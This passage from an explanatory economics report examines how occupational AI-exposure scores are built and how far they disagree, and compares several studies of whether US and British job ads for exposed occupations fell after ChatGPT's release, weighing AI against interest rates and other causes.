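The calculation of beta treats all ten tasks equally, but Eloundou and colleagues give the tasks that O\*NET labels "core" twice the weight of those it labels "supplemental". If greeting patients and preparing rooms were supplemental, beta would rise to 12 ÷ 18, or 0.67.

A catalogue clerk might have five directly exposed data-entry tasks and five manual ones. The clerk's beta would be 0.50, lower than the administrator's. But if people use AI to automate four of the data-entry tasks and to assist with the fifth, the clerk's observed exposure is 0.45, three times the administrator's.

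The difference can change whether a study puts an occupation in its more exposed or less exposed group. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, applied Anthropic's score to Lightcast job ads and treated occupations scoring at least 0.2 as highly exposed. Under that rule, the administrator would be in the less exposed group, even though the job's beta score is twice that of the average occupation.

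Even two scores from Anthropic's data may have very different scales. Dodini and Smith also used an Anthropic metric, which they interpret as the share of an occupation's tasks that AI can automate. In their data, medical records technicians score nearly 5%. They describe a fall of 2 percentage points as nearly half the mean, which implies a mean of about 4%. Their main estimates are for a gap of 10 points, more than twice that mean, so these estimates are not directly comparable with a result for occupations above and below 0.2.

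### Exposed or replaceable

Eloundou and colleagues define exposure without distinguishing between AI that helps workers and AI that displaces them, as do Felten and his co-authors. Their measures therefore don't establish that AI will replace anyone.

An average can also hide how exposure varies across a job's tasks. Two occupations might both have a beta of 0.5, one because AI needs added software for every task and the other because AI can do half the tasks directly and none of the rest. Liberty Street Economics notes that a single task AI can't do may limit how far a firm can automate the whole job. Anthropic cites theoretical work by Gans and Goldfarb (2025) in which jobs may disappear only once AI has reached every task. The order of tasks can matter too, because AI that handles several consecutive steps avoids the handovers between them.

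A study can separate exposure from substitution by comparing jobs that are equally exposed to AI but not equally replaceable by it. Suppose translators and lawyers both have a beta of 0.6, but people mostly use AI to automate translation and only to assist with legal work. If ads for translators fall by 14% and ads for lawyers by 6%, exposure cannot explain the 8-point gap, because it is the same for both. Translators and lawyers also differ in many other ways, so a convincing study would need to find the same pattern across hundreds of occupations.

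*Canaries in the Coal Mine* makes this kind of comparison with payroll data. Its regression includes three measures of how people use Claude for each occupation's tasks:

*change in employment = a + b₁ × overall use + b₂ × automating use + b₃ × assisting use*

With all three included, b₂ compares occupations with similar overall use but different amounts of automation. For workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 was about 10 percentage points lower for each additional standard deviation of automating use. The effect shrank steadily with age. Among workers over 40, employment was slightly higher in occupations with more assisting use. The same regression would work with job ads as the outcome.

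This is better evidence of substitution than a link with beta alone, but it depends on how Claude classifies its own conversations. The labels describe how a person used the AI, which may not reflect how the employer's hiring changed. A programmer who hands Claude a whole function to write counts as automating, even if the firm then hires more programmers to take on more projects.

Another approach looks at whether AI raises or lowers the expertise a job requires, which beta cannot capture. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey (2026), who used hundreds of millions of ads from 39 countries and found that only automation that lowers expertise predicted job losses and stagnant wages.

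### How far the scores disagree

Indices designed for generative AI mostly agree on the broad ranking of jobs. Henseke and colleagues built one by asking AI models to rate tasks and weighting the ratings by how important British workers said each task was. Its rank correlations with other generative AI measures were between 0.75 and 0.80, but its correlation with Frey and Osborne's 2017 estimates of automation risk was −0.58. Lund and colleagues cite a finding by Frank and colleagues (2025) that exposure scores often correlate weakly or even negatively with each other. This is probably partly because the comparison included scores for both language models and older technologies.

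However, the measures may agree largely because desk work is easy to distinguish from manual work. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores tasks by whether AI could learn them through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with feedback. Its scores had a correlation with beta of 0.91 to 0.92 across all tasks, but only 0.38 to 0.43 once tasks that AI could not physically do were excluded. Almost any index will therefore rank programmers above cooks, but the choice of index could change a comparison between programmers and accountants. EIG (2025), a US think tank, reported consistent employment results across five exposure measures. This supports its own findings, but the results of a study of office jobs alone could still depend more on the choice of measure.

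When an AI model does the rating, the choice of model also matters. Henseke and colleagues gave nine models the same instructions and the same 1,100 combinations of task and occupation group. The models ranked jobs fairly similarly, with correlations from 0.74 to 0.92, but the scores themselves varied widely. The share of British jobs scoring above 0.5 ranged from under 0.1% to 38%, depending on the model. Repeating the ratings with the same model changed little, but switching between versions of Google's Gemini changed the ranking about as much as switching to another company's model.

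Yin, Vu and Persico (2026), in *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, found a similar problem with the method behind beta. They applied it with three newer models and got average exposures that differed by a factor of 3.6. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, GPT-4 rated economists as 10% exposed, GPT-5 just over 50% and Claude 80%. Part of the disagreement must come from how each model applies the instructions, and not from improvements in AI, which would raise the ratings, because Henseke and colleagues found that average exposure fell from 0.40 to 0.29 across three generations of Gemini.

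How much the choice of exposure measure weakens a study's conclusions depends on the study's design. Henseke and colleagues found that British pay has fallen by about 2% since 2022 in more exposed jobs relative to less exposed ones. All nine models gave this result, and the choice of model accounted for only about 5% of the uncertainty. For British job ads, the choice of model accounted for 98% of the uncertainty once the analysis allowed for remote work, and even the direction of the change varied between models. Exposed jobs and remote jobs overlap so much that little independent variation in exposure was left, and that variation differed between models. Yin and colleagues' county-level estimates also changed sign, from a significant negative effect to an insignificant positive one.

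It is safest to rank occupations instead of using a cut-off such as 0.5, and to repeat the analysis with several raters. Averaging the nine models' ratings raised reliability from 0.75 to 0.96, but it can't remove errors that all the models share. The models were probably trained on many of the same articles about which jobs AI threatens, and may repeat the same mistakes. Scores based on the text of each ad avoid some of the problems of occupational averages, but they also depend on the rater.

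### When hiring affects the score

A score based on AI use after 2022 may partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to explain. Suppose software firms stop hiring because interest rates have risen. Each remaining programmer has more work and uses AI to keep up, so programming gets a high observed exposure. A researcher would then find that job ads fell most where exposure was highest, even though AI had not caused the fall.

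The bias can also go the other way. If a firm replaces its copywriters and stops producing copy, the workers and their tasks no longer appear in the records. Yin and Ogut (2026) argue in *Who Uses AI?* that usage data therefore capture AI's help to its current users better than the replacement of workers. Anthropic's score should catch part of this automation because it includes some use by companies that connect Claude directly to their own software, but only if the company uses Claude.

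Timing is another difficulty. The Anthropic data that Yin and Ogut describe begin in December 2024, but Dodini and Smith report that job ads had already fallen by the end of 2023. Anyone who uses these data to explain the earlier fall has to assume that the same jobs were already using AI then.

Usage scores also depend on who a product's customers are. Computer and mathematical workers make up 3.4% of US employment but account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of its business use. Yin and Ogut rebuilt a score from beta and shares of conversations. Changing only the source of the conversations, from consumer to business use, reversed the sign of the estimated effect on employment. Reweighting the data to match the US workforce shrank the estimates by 93% for Claude and by 42% for Microsoft's Copilot. The exact percentages may not apply to Anthropic's own score, which counts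 a task when its use passes a minimum and so should be less sensitive to a few heavy users.

The age of the older indices is partly an advantage in a study of what changed after ChatGPT. Beta is a poor guide to what AI can do in 2026, but its raters judged capabilities in early 2023, before most of the changes in hiring. Rating the tasks again with a current model would update the score, but the new ratings could reflect how people already use AI, since newer models may have learned from reports of that use. Henseke and colleagues tested for this in six comparisons between older and newer models. In one comparison, the newer model gave higher ratings than the older one to the tasks that people most often brought to Claude.

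If a fall in ads appears when using observed exposure but not beta or the 2021 index, there are at least two possible reasons. Data on actual use may identify replaceable jobs better than judgements of capability do, or weak hiring may have changed who was using AI. Researchers could investigate this by rebuilding the score with usage data from a country where hiring in those occupations held up.

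## Estimating the change since ChatGPT

Five US studies have used Lightcast data to test whether ads for occupations exposed to AI fell by more than other ads after ChatGPT came out. Economists at the World Bank, the Dallas Fed and an Italian research centre found a relative fall and attribute it to AI. The New York Fed found a fall that had begun before ChatGPT, and economists at the Federal Reserve Board in Washington found no fall in firms or industries that adopted AI. The studies compare different things, which explains a good part of the disagreement, though probably not all of it.

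### The two equations

The basic method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an exposed group with the change in a less exposed group over the same period:

*effect = (exposed after − exposed before) − (others after − others before)*

Researchers usually take the logarithm of the number of ads, so that a 10% fall counts the same in an occupation with 500 ads as in one with 50,000. They then estimate the effect with a regression:

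*ln Y(o,t) = a(o) + q(t) + b × E(o) × P(t) + u(o,t)*

Y(o,t) is the number of ads for occupation *o* in quarter *t*. a(o) accounts for each occupation's usual level of ads, and q(t) removes anything that affects all occupations equally in a quarter, such as a recession. E(o) is 1 for exposed occupations and 0 for the rest, or it can be a score of how exposed each occupation is. P(t) is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards, and u(o,t) is the variation the other terms don't explain. The effect is b, so a value of −0.09 means that ads for exposed occupations fell by 8.6% relative to the others, because exp(−0.09) is 0.914.

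This is an effect of AI only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without it. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the groups were moving in parallel beforehand. To do so they use an event study, which replaces the single b with a separate estimate for each quarter:

*ln Y(o,t) = a(o) + q(t) + Σ b(k) × E(o) × D(k,t) + u(o,t)*

D(k,t) is 1 when quarter *t* is quarter *k*, and 0 otherwise. The sum leaves out one quarter, the baseline, so each b(k) is the gap between the groups in quarter *k* minus the gap in the baseline quarter. A gap that was already opening before ChatGPT's release is called a pre-trend, and it would show up as estimates drifting downwards in those quarters.

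### Why the baseline matters

Suppose the number of ads in two groups of occupations changed as follows.

| | Early 2022 | Autumn 2022 | Late 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 1,000 | 900 | 700 |
| Other occupations | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Exposed as a share of others | 100% | 90% | 87.5% |

Ads for exposed occupations fell by 12.5% relative to the others from early 2022, but by only 2.8% from autumn 2022, just before ChatGPT (87.5 ÷ 90 = 0.972), because they had already fallen by 10% between those two dates. A before-and-after regression that averages the two earlier dates gives a fall of 7.8%.

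All three figures are arithmetically correct, but most of the 12.5% fall happened before ChatGPT was released. If the gap had kept widening at its early-2022 pace, it would have been well over 12.5% by late 2023, so the decline arguably slowed after the release. A single before-and-after estimate hides this timing. An event study with autumn 2022 as its baseline would show it, with a point about 11% above zero for early 2022 and one 2.8% below zero for late 2023.

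### How far ads for exposed occupations have fallen

In *Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI*, a World Bank working paper, Liu, Wang and Yu (2025) compared occupations that are equally exposed to AI but differ in how easily it could replace them. They counted 285 million job ads from the start of 2018 to mid-2025 by state, industry, occupation and quarter. To score how replaceable each occupation is, they reversed an index by Pizzinelli and co-authors (2023) that rates six features of a job, including how much responsibility it carries and how routine it is. General secretaries and college teachers, for example, are both highly exposed, but secretaries score as much easier to replace.

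Ads for occupations with above-median replaceability fell by an average of 12% relative to the rest. The gap was 6% in the first year after ChatGPT, 14% in the second and 18% in the third. The average depends heavily on the controls, as a series of increasingly strict regressions by Liu and colleagues makes clear:

| What the regression compares | Average relative fall |
|---|---|
| All occupations, removing only economy-wide changes | 23% |
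| Occupations in the same state and industry | 18% |
| Occupations in the same state and industry, with similar AI exposure | 12% |

Nearly half of the initial gap therefore came from something other than replaceability. The falls also varied by industry. They were about 40% in administrative support and 30% in professional services, but there was no significant fall in finance. Liu and colleagues suggest that regulation or specialised knowledge may protect some industries. That is possible, but finance employs many people in exposed office jobs, so replacement alone doesn't easily explain the lack of a significant fall there.

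To test whether the result could be chance, Liu and colleagues randomly labelled half of all occupations "replaceable" and ran the regression again, 400 times. None of the random groupings produced a third-year fall as large as the one they found, but about 6.5% produced a first-year fall at least as large. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the later falls. The test cannot rule out other causes, because replaceable jobs also differ from the rest in ways that random groups do not, such as how easily people can do them from home.

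The speed of the fall is also a little suspicious. Ads for replaceable occupations were already down about 5% in the first quarter of 2023, only months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. Liu and colleagues point to how quickly people took up ChatGPT and how easily firms can change their hiring plans. But few firms can have reorganised their work around it by then, so some of the early fall probably reflected firms' expectations about AI or had nothing to do with AI.

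A more technical weakness is that many combinations of state, industry and occupation had no ads in a given quarter, and zero has no logarithm. Liu and colleagues instead used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which behaves like a logarithm for large numbers but equals zero at zero. They acknowledge that with many zeros the results can depend on the units, so counting ads in hundreds could give a different percentage than counting them one by one, but they consider the method a workable approximation with so much data.

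*Generative AI and Posted Labor Demand* (Cerina, Nobili and Rosso, 2026) found a drop of a similar order of magnitude with a different design. It used 368 million ads from 2016 to 2025 to compare the most exposed quarter of occupations with less exposed ones in the same metropolitan area, industry and month. Ads for the exposed quarter fell by 8.6% after ChatGPT's release. This figure is not directly comparable with the World Bank's 12%, because the World Bank study treats half of occupations as replaceable.

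Comparing jobs within one local industry rules out many other explanations. If Austin's software companies all cut back because investors stopped funding them, the regression does not attribute that to AI. But if those companies cut their programmers more than their receptionists, for any reason, the regression would attribute the difference to AI. Cerina and colleagues also found that the fall was concentrated in occupations where people use language models, not in those where AI is merely capable of doing the work. Replacement would produce this pattern, but changes in hiring can also affect a measure based on usage.

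Dodini and Smith, at the Dallas Fed, compared occupations in the same industry and estimated how much job ads fell for each extra ten percentage points of AI exposure. In Texas, the relative fall was 5% by the end of 2023 and about 8% by the first quarter of 2025. The same model gave similar results for the whole United States.

If occupations lost 8% of their ads for every ten points of exposure, one with average exposure, about 4% on Dodini and Smith's scale, would have lost about 3%. That is close to their own estimate for all Texas ads on Lightcast. They think AI reduced those ads by 1.8% in 2024 and 2.6% in 2025.

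Difference-in-differences measures only the gap between more and less exposed jobs, so these totals also assume that AI had no effect on jobs with zero exposure. If firms spent some of what they saved by using AI on hiring electricians or sales staff, part of the gap is extra demand for those jobs, and the total fell by less than 2.6%. If AI also reduced demand for jobs with zero exposure, for example because clerks who lost work spent less in restaurants, the total fell by more.

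### Whether the fall began before ChatGPT

In a Liberty Street Economics post, Audoly, Guerin and Topa also found that ads for exposed occupations had fallen relative to others, but they concluded that AI was not the main reason for the hiring slowdown. They set two conditions for attributing a change to AI. Before ChatGPT, the difference between the groups should be statistically indistinguishable from its baseline level in the third quarter of 2022. Afterwards, a lasting gap should open, ideally one that grows.

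Neither condition held in their event study, which covers 2018 to 2025. The groups began to diverge before 2022, there was no clear additional break after ChatGPT, and the gap stopped growing after 2023. The New York Fed's business surveys are consistent with this reading, since many more firms in its district report retraining workers in exposed occupations than reducing hiring.

The early start is the more serious problem for the claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations were already diverging from other occupations, and the cause, perhaps remote work or the pandemic hiring boom, may have continued. The stable gap is more ambiguous. An employer who permanently needs 8% fewer recruits will place 8% fewer ads every year, which in an event study looks like a single step down followed by a flat line. However, AI improved a great deal between 2023 and 2025 and many more firms adopted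 it, so one would expect the gap to have widened if AI was replacing workers on any scale.

British data show a similar pattern. Henseke and colleagues used the same baseline quarter and found that the relationship between AI exposure and job ads was already changing before ChatGPT's release.

The World Bank study uses the same database but finds no pre-trend, a result that depends on how it controls for exposure to generative AI. In its preferred version, which uses a 2023 index made for generative AI, the estimates for 2018 to 2022 are close to zero, and a formal test does not reject parallel trends (p = 0.66). Liu and colleagues also ran the event study without controlling for exposure, and in that version ads for replaceable occupations were already falling before ChatGPT, as part of a long decline. The same happened when they controlled for exposure with the 2021 index by Felten and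 co-authors.

This is the clearest evidence on why the studies disagree. With the same ads, replaceable occupations and industry controls, the pre-trend appeared only when the exposure control was left out. Liu and colleagues conclude that the control is essential, because without it they would be comparing occupations that were going to diverge anyway. This is reasonable, since exposed office jobs as a whole had an unusual few years around the pandemic. But it also makes their causal claim depend on a particular index. When they used a 2025 update of that index, the estimated fall was slightly smaller and was statistically significant only in the second year.

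### Reconciling the New York and Dallas results

The New York and Dallas studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that job ads for exposed occupations fell relative to others. They differ over whether the fall continued after 2023 and whether AI caused it. Dodini and Smith do not discuss whether the gap began to open before ChatGPT, which is the main point of the New York study.

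The five studies differ in several ways at once:

| Study | Groups compared | Main controls | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Occupations above and below median replaceability | State, industry and AI exposure | 12% relative fall |
| Cerina and colleagues | Most exposed quarter of occupations and less exposed ones | Metropolitan area, industry and month | 8.6% relative fall |
| Dodini and Smith | Occupations by exposure score | Industry | 8% relative fall per ten points |
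| Liberty Street Economics | Occupations scoring at least 0.2 and the rest | Occupation and quarter | Relative fall that began before ChatGPT |
| Liu and Webber | Industries and firms by AI adoption | Industry or firm, and month | No fall |

The New York and Dallas Feds both used AI exposure scores from Anthropic, but almost certainly different ones. New York appears to have used the observed exposure score from Massenkoff and McCrory's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026). Medical record specialists are among the most exposed occupations on that score, according to Axios' *Anthropic launches AI job destruction detector* (2026), but medical records technicians score only a little above average in the Dallas data. The choice of score probably affects the results, but neither study reports results with the other's score, so the size of the effect is unknown.

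The New York study uses a cut-off of 0.2, which puts an occupation that scores 0.2 in the same group as computer programmers, who score about 0.75. If AI mainly replaced work at the top of the scale, this grouping would dilute the effect. But the post reports similar results with other cut-offs, so the choice of 0.2 probably made little difference to the results. A continuous score like Dodini and Smith's gives more influence to occupations at the extremes, and the highest scores in their data belong mostly to software, web design and other computer-heavy jobs. If those jobs declined for reasons other than AI, the Dallas estimate would pick up more of that decline than the New York one.

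**Industry controls.** Dodini and Smith compare occupations within an industry, which prevents a slump in technology from looking like an effect of AI. The New York regression removes lasting differences between occupations and economy-wide changes, but the post mentions no industry control. Such controls can matter. Adding state and industry controls reduced the World Bank's estimate from 23% to 18%. But their absence doesn't explain why the New York post reached a more sceptical conclusion, because leaving out industry controls should normally make the fall look larger. Industry controls alone are also unlikely to remove the pre-trend, since the World Bank's pre-trend remained when the regression compared jobs within the same state and industry.

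**Weights.** If a regression gives all occupations equal weight, one with 50 ads influences the result as much as one with 50,000. The New York study weights occupations by their number of ads in 2019, and the World Bank study uses 2017. Both years precede ChatGPT, so AI cannot have affected the weights. Liu and colleagues got broadly the same result without weights. Dodini and Smith don't describe their weights, so weighting could explain the difference in results, but there is no evidence that it does.

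The two studies may use different baselines, which could matter a great deal. The New York study measures everything from the third quarter of 2022. Dodini and Smith describe their estimates as changes relative to the period before ChatGPT, without naming a quarter in the text. If their baseline is earlier, or an average of several years, some of the 5% fall they found by the end of 2023 may have happened before ChatGPT. That part would be the same early decline that the New York study found. But a baseline affects every later estimate equally, so it cannot explain why the Dallas gap widened from 5% to 8% after 2023 while the New York gap did not.

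**Date of the data.** Lightcast's revision of January 2026 may also play a part. Liu, Yu and Wang's *Reproducibility package for Labor Demand in the Age of Generative AI* (2025) records that they obtained their data on July 5, 2025, before the revision. The New York study includes ads from January 2026, so its data were probably revised. To take invented figures, if the revision raised ads for exposed occupations by 8% and others by 3%, it would have narrowed the gap by almost 5%. A change like that might help to explain why New York's gap levels off while the World Bank's keeps growing. However, Dodini and Smith also use data up to early 2026, and they find a continuing fall among Texas firms.

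The evidence therefore explains only part of why the estimates differ. Regressions run on the same data show that controls for exposure and industry change the World Bank's estimate, and that exposure controls can remove the pre-trend. They also give some reason to discount the cut-off, the weights and the focus on Texas as explanations. The exposure score, the baseline and the date of the data are plausible reasons for the rest of the disagreement between the New York and Dallas Feds, but nobody appears to have tested them. A researcher could do so fairly easily by downloading Lightcast data once, running both Feds' regressions with both Anthropic scores, and plotting every quarter from 2018.

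### Junior and senior ads

If AI mainly replaces the work of beginners, ads for junior jobs should fall by more than ads for senior jobs in the same occupations. In the World Bank study, ads for replaceable occupations fell in the second and third years after ChatGPT's release by 19% where they required up to two years' experience, by 14% for three to five years and by 10% for six or more. But Liberty Street Economics found no clear divergence between junior and senior ads within highly exposed occupations.

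The two studies define seniority differently. Liu and colleagues use the years of experience stated in the ad, but 55% of the ads in their data state none. The New York post uses Lightcast's labels. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reports that Lightcast labels an ad intermediate unless it contains clear language about seniority. An ad for a "marketing analyst" that would suit a new graduate may therefore count as neither junior nor senior. The New York comparison of junior and senior ads leaves out this middle group, which may include many first jobs.

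Timing may matter more than definitions. Cerina and colleagues found that ads for junior jobs in exposed occupations fell considerably more than ads for senior ones after ChatGPT came out. They also found that this gap had opened in 2021 and 2022, during the recovery from the pandemic, and that its trend did not change with ChatGPT's release. Differences in remote work accounted for what would have looked like an effect of ChatGPT in a simple before-and-after comparison.

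The World Bank's estimates by experience group the later quarters into two periods and compare both with everything before ChatGPT, so a gap that opened in 2021 would count as an effect of AI. The New York and Italian studies reach different conclusions about whether junior ads fell further, but both find no distinctive change in the balance between junior and senior ads at the end of 2022. Job ads alone provide only weak evidence that ChatGPT started a new decline in junior hiring.

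### Why a firm's total may not fall

Liu and Webber, the economists at the Federal Reserve Board, asked whether adopting AI leads firms to advertise fewer jobs in total. Their regression relates a month's ads to AI adoption some months earlier:

*ln Y(i,t) = a + b × A(i,t−k) + controls + m(t) + u(i,t)*

Here A(i,t−k) is adoption by firm or industry *i*, measured *k* months earlier, and m(t) removes changes that affect all firms in a month. The delay *k* was set to 1, 3, 6 and 12 months in turn, since nobody knows how long AI takes to affect hiring.

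For industries, they measured adoption by the share of businesses that told the Census Bureau they had used AI in the past two weeks or planned to use it in the next six months. Seven of the eight estimates were positive, though only one was statistically significant. The estimates are imprecise because they cover only 72 industries. The standard error for the six-month delay implies that an industry where 10% of firms used AI, roughly the average, could have had anywhere from 4% fewer to 3% more ads than an industry where none did. That range includes the Dallas estimate of a 2.6% fall for all Texas ads in 2025, so these results do not contradict it.

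The estimates for individual firms are far more precise, because they cover over a million firms. Here adoption means the share of a firm's earlier ads that asked for AI or machine learning skills. Firms with higher adoption posted slightly more jobs one to six months later. For the average firm, the effect is a rise in postings of between 0.04% and 0.13%, which Liu and Webber treat as zero. They don't interpret even this small rise as causal, since firms that invest in AI may have been growing anyway.

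The regression's measure of adoption is weak because it relies on firms asking for AI skills. A retailer that buys a chatbot for its call centre and stops advertising for agents may never ask for such skills, so it would count as a firm that hasn't adopted AI. The measure mostly identifies firms that recruit people to build or run AI systems, and these firms may well be expanding. The data also begin in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT's release, so any earlier fall in a firm's ads is already part of its starting level.

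Even with a perfect measure of AI adoption, a firm's postings for exposed occupations can fall sharply while its total postings do not. For example, a firm might use AI to handle routine paperwork and spend the savings on more sales and repair staff.

| | Ads before | Ads after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed occupations | 40 | 32 | −20% |
| Other occupations | 60 | 68 | +13% |
| Whole firm | 100 | 100 | 0% |

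A study of occupations would compare 32/40 with 68/60 and correctly report a relative fall of 29%, while a study of firms would correctly report no change. The 29% is larger than the actual 20% fall because the comparison group grew, partly as a result of the same use of AI. Liu and Webber suggest something similar, writing that if AI has hit some occupations hard, firms must have offset the losses by hiring for other priorities.

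In Texas the offset seems to have been incomplete. Dodini and Smith calculated each firm's exposure from the occupations it advertised before ChatGPT, then tracked the same firms. The more exposed firms had reduced their total ads by 5–6% by mid-2024 and by 8–9% by early 2026. They also shifted the remaining ads towards less exposed jobs. Since this measure covers any firm with a lot of work that AI could do, it would include the retailer with the call centre. That may be why Dodini and Smith find a fall in firms' totals and Liu and Webber don't. The difference could also arise because the Dallas data start earlier.

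More recent data suggest that the effect on firms may depend on the kind of AI. In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, which use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. They measured how closely each listed company's share price followed weekly growth in the use of agents on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to more than 400 AI models. They then matched 1,784 companies to 34.8 million Lightcast job ads.

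A company whose exposure to agents was one standard deviation higher had 2.1% lower growth in ads over the next six months and 3.2% lower growth over nine. Borri and colleagues also ran an event study around the September 2025 release of Claude Code 2.0, a version of Anthropic's programming agent. They found no significant difference between more and less exposed companies before the release. In the six months after it, growth in ads was 4.7% lower for each additional standard deviation of exposure. The lower growth was in ads for non-senior jobs, with no significant change for senior ones.

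Once Borri and colleagues accounted for agents, exposure to AI in general was not significantly related to later ads, and the usual occupational exposure scores did little to predict a company's total ads. Liu and Webber's data end in November 2025, barely two months after the release that Borri and colleagues study, so both papers could be right if ordinary chatbots did not affect firms' total hiring but agents did.

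It is too early to be confident of that. Listed companies account for only about 18% of Lightcast's ads, and Borri and colleagues estimate each company's exposure from about 26 weeks of share prices, which move for many reasons. A company's shares might rise along with the use of agents because investors expect it to cut costs anyway, and its ads would then fall without agents replacing anyone. Borri and colleagues checked their measure against companies' official filings over the next six months. Companies one standard deviation more exposed were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention AI agents, so the measure does have some connection to agents, but it is modest.

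## Testing explanations other than AI

Other things besides AI changed for office workers around 2022. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates that March, and technology companies ended their pandemic hiring boom. Remote work also became permanent in many offices, which may have made employers less willing to train beginners and more willing to move jobs abroad. These changes mostly affected programmers, analysts and clerks, whose jobs also score high on AI exposure, so comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones does not remove their effects.

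Researchers can still separate the causes to some extent, because each should affect different jobs at different times. If higher interest rates caused the fall in ads, ads for rate-sensitive jobs should have fallen whether or not AI could do the work, and should recover as rates come down. A correction after over-hiring should be largest where hiring grew most in 2021, and should end once ads are back near their pre-pandemic level. Remote work should have changed hiring for jobs that people can do from home, even where AI is little help. If employers moved jobs abroad, they should be advertising more of them in cheaper countries.

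### The case for interest rates

Iscenko and Curto Millet sorted 238 million US ads from September 2019 to August 2025 into five groups by the beta scores of their occupations. Ads in the most exposed group peaked in March and April 2022 and fell sharply for the rest of the year. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so it cannot have caused the first seven months of the fall. Researchers at the New York Fed also found that the relative decline began before ChatGPT.

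Iscenko and Curto Millet also doubt that firms could have replaced staff so soon after ChatGPT's release. In Stanford's payroll data, nearly half of the fall in employment among young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023. But OpenAI first let other companies build ChatGPT's model into their software in March 2023, and it launched a version for large businesses that August. In late 2023, fewer than 10% of large US businesses told the Census Bureau they planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

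Curto Millet is Google's chief economist, and Iscenko is AI and economy lead on the same team. Google sells AI, so it benefits if people do not blame AI for lost jobs. Anyone with access to Lightcast can check the date of the peak, but explaining the peak takes more judgement.

Iscenko and Curto Millet's explanation is that occupations exposed to AI are unusually sensitive to interest rates. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance and insurance, or professional and technical services, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth. They consider these sectors among the most sensitive to the cost of capital. They add that exposed occupations lost more of their ads in early 2020, when generative AI could not have been the reason.

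The 2020 comparison is good evidence that employers quickly stop advertising exposed jobs when the outlook worsens. But it is not evidence about the effect of raising interest rates, because the Federal Reserve cut them almost to zero in March 2020. The timing in 2022 also fits the interest-rate explanation a little too closely, since the first increase was only a quarter of a percentage point and firms normally take months to respond to more expensive credit. Some may have acted early because they expected larger increases. If so, firms could equally have acted early on their expectations of AI after ChatGPT was released.

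### How a hiring freeze shrinks the youngest group

Iscenko and Curto Millet also explain how a general fall in hiring can look specific to young workers. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers at each age from 22 to 65. Each year, 100 people join at 22 and 100 retire. Employers then hire nobody for a year and lay nobody off.

After that year everyone is a year older and nobody is 22. The group aged 22 to 25 now contains only the people who were 22 to 24, so it has shrunk by 25%, from 400 to 300. The group aged 26 to 30 has lost last year's 30-year-olds but gained last year's 25-year-olds, so it still has 500. Total employment has fallen by only 2.3%, from 4,400 to 4,300.

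A smaller but lasting cut in hiring has a similar effect, spread over several years. The table compares the one-year freeze with a permanent cut from 100 hires a year to 80.

| Years since the change | Workers aged 22–25 after a one-year freeze | Workers aged 22–25 after a permanent 20% cut in hiring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −25% | −5% |
| 2 | −25% | −10% |
| 3 | −25% | −15% |
| 4 | −25% | −20% |
| 5 | No change | −20% |

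The freeze causes a sudden drop that lasts four years, until the missing recruits would have turned 26 and left the youngest group. With the permanent cut, that group keeps shrinking for four years even though hiring fell only once. A widening gap in youth employment alone therefore doesn't show that AI is replacing more people each year.

The arithmetic is correct, but an employer that stopped hiring because of AI would produce the same figures as one that stopped because of interest rates. If hiring had frozen equally in every occupation, the number of young workers would have fallen equally in all of them, leaving no gap between exposed and less exposed jobs. Iscenko and Curto Millet's explanation works only if hiring fell further in exposed occupations, and the example doesn't explain why it would have, though it does explain why young workers lost out.

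Their evidence from ads is more useful here. Within the most exposed occupations, ads for junior and senior jobs fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and the junior ads stabilised sooner. If firms had been using AI mainly to replace beginners, junior ads should have fallen further than senior ones. However, this result relies on Lightcast's seniority labels. The World Bank study used stated experience instead and found a larger fall in junior ads.

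### The Stanford authors' reply

In February 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen addressed both arguments in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. They compared each occupation's AI exposure with an estimate of how strongly its employment responds to interest rates, and found that more exposed occupations respond less on average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates but has little exposure to AI. They also split occupations in half by rate sensitivity. In both halves, employment of young workers fell further in the most exposed occupations than in the average one.

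The estimates of rate sensitivity come from a 2020 study by Zens, Böck and Zörner, which Iscenko and Curto Millet cite for the opposite conclusion. They say it found that changes in monetary policy disproportionately affect workers whose tasks are easy to automate. But in 2020, "easy to automate" probably meant routine work suited to earlier machines and software. The jobs exposed to generative AI are mostly different, so the Stanford comparison is more relevant.

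The estimates of rate sensitivity have weaknesses, some of which Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out. They use broad groups of occupations and do not separate young workers, who may be more vulnerable when credit tightens. They also measure employment, while Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument starts with job ads. A software company could respond to higher interest rates by withdrawing its ads but keeping its staff, and an estimate based on employment would show little effect at first.

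When the Stanford researchers control for changes in each firm's overall employment, the relative decline for young workers in the most exposed jobs becomes notable only in 2024. They accept that something else probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. The control removes the effect of anything that hits a whole firm, such as higher interest rates, but not the effect of a shock to only some of its jobs, such as a cancelled software project. It could also remove part of AI's effect if AI led a firm to hire fewer people of every kind.

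With that control, the decline grew from 13% in data to July 2025 to about 16% by October, a year after the Federal Reserve had started cutting rates in September 2024. Interest rates alone do not easily explain why the decline grew. Weak hiring since 2022 could still explain some of it, because a lasting cut in hiring keeps shrinking the youngest group for four years. The evidence so far favors Iscenko and Curto Millet's argument for 2022 and 2023, and the Stanford authors' argument for the period since.

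### A break in hiring at ChatGPT's release

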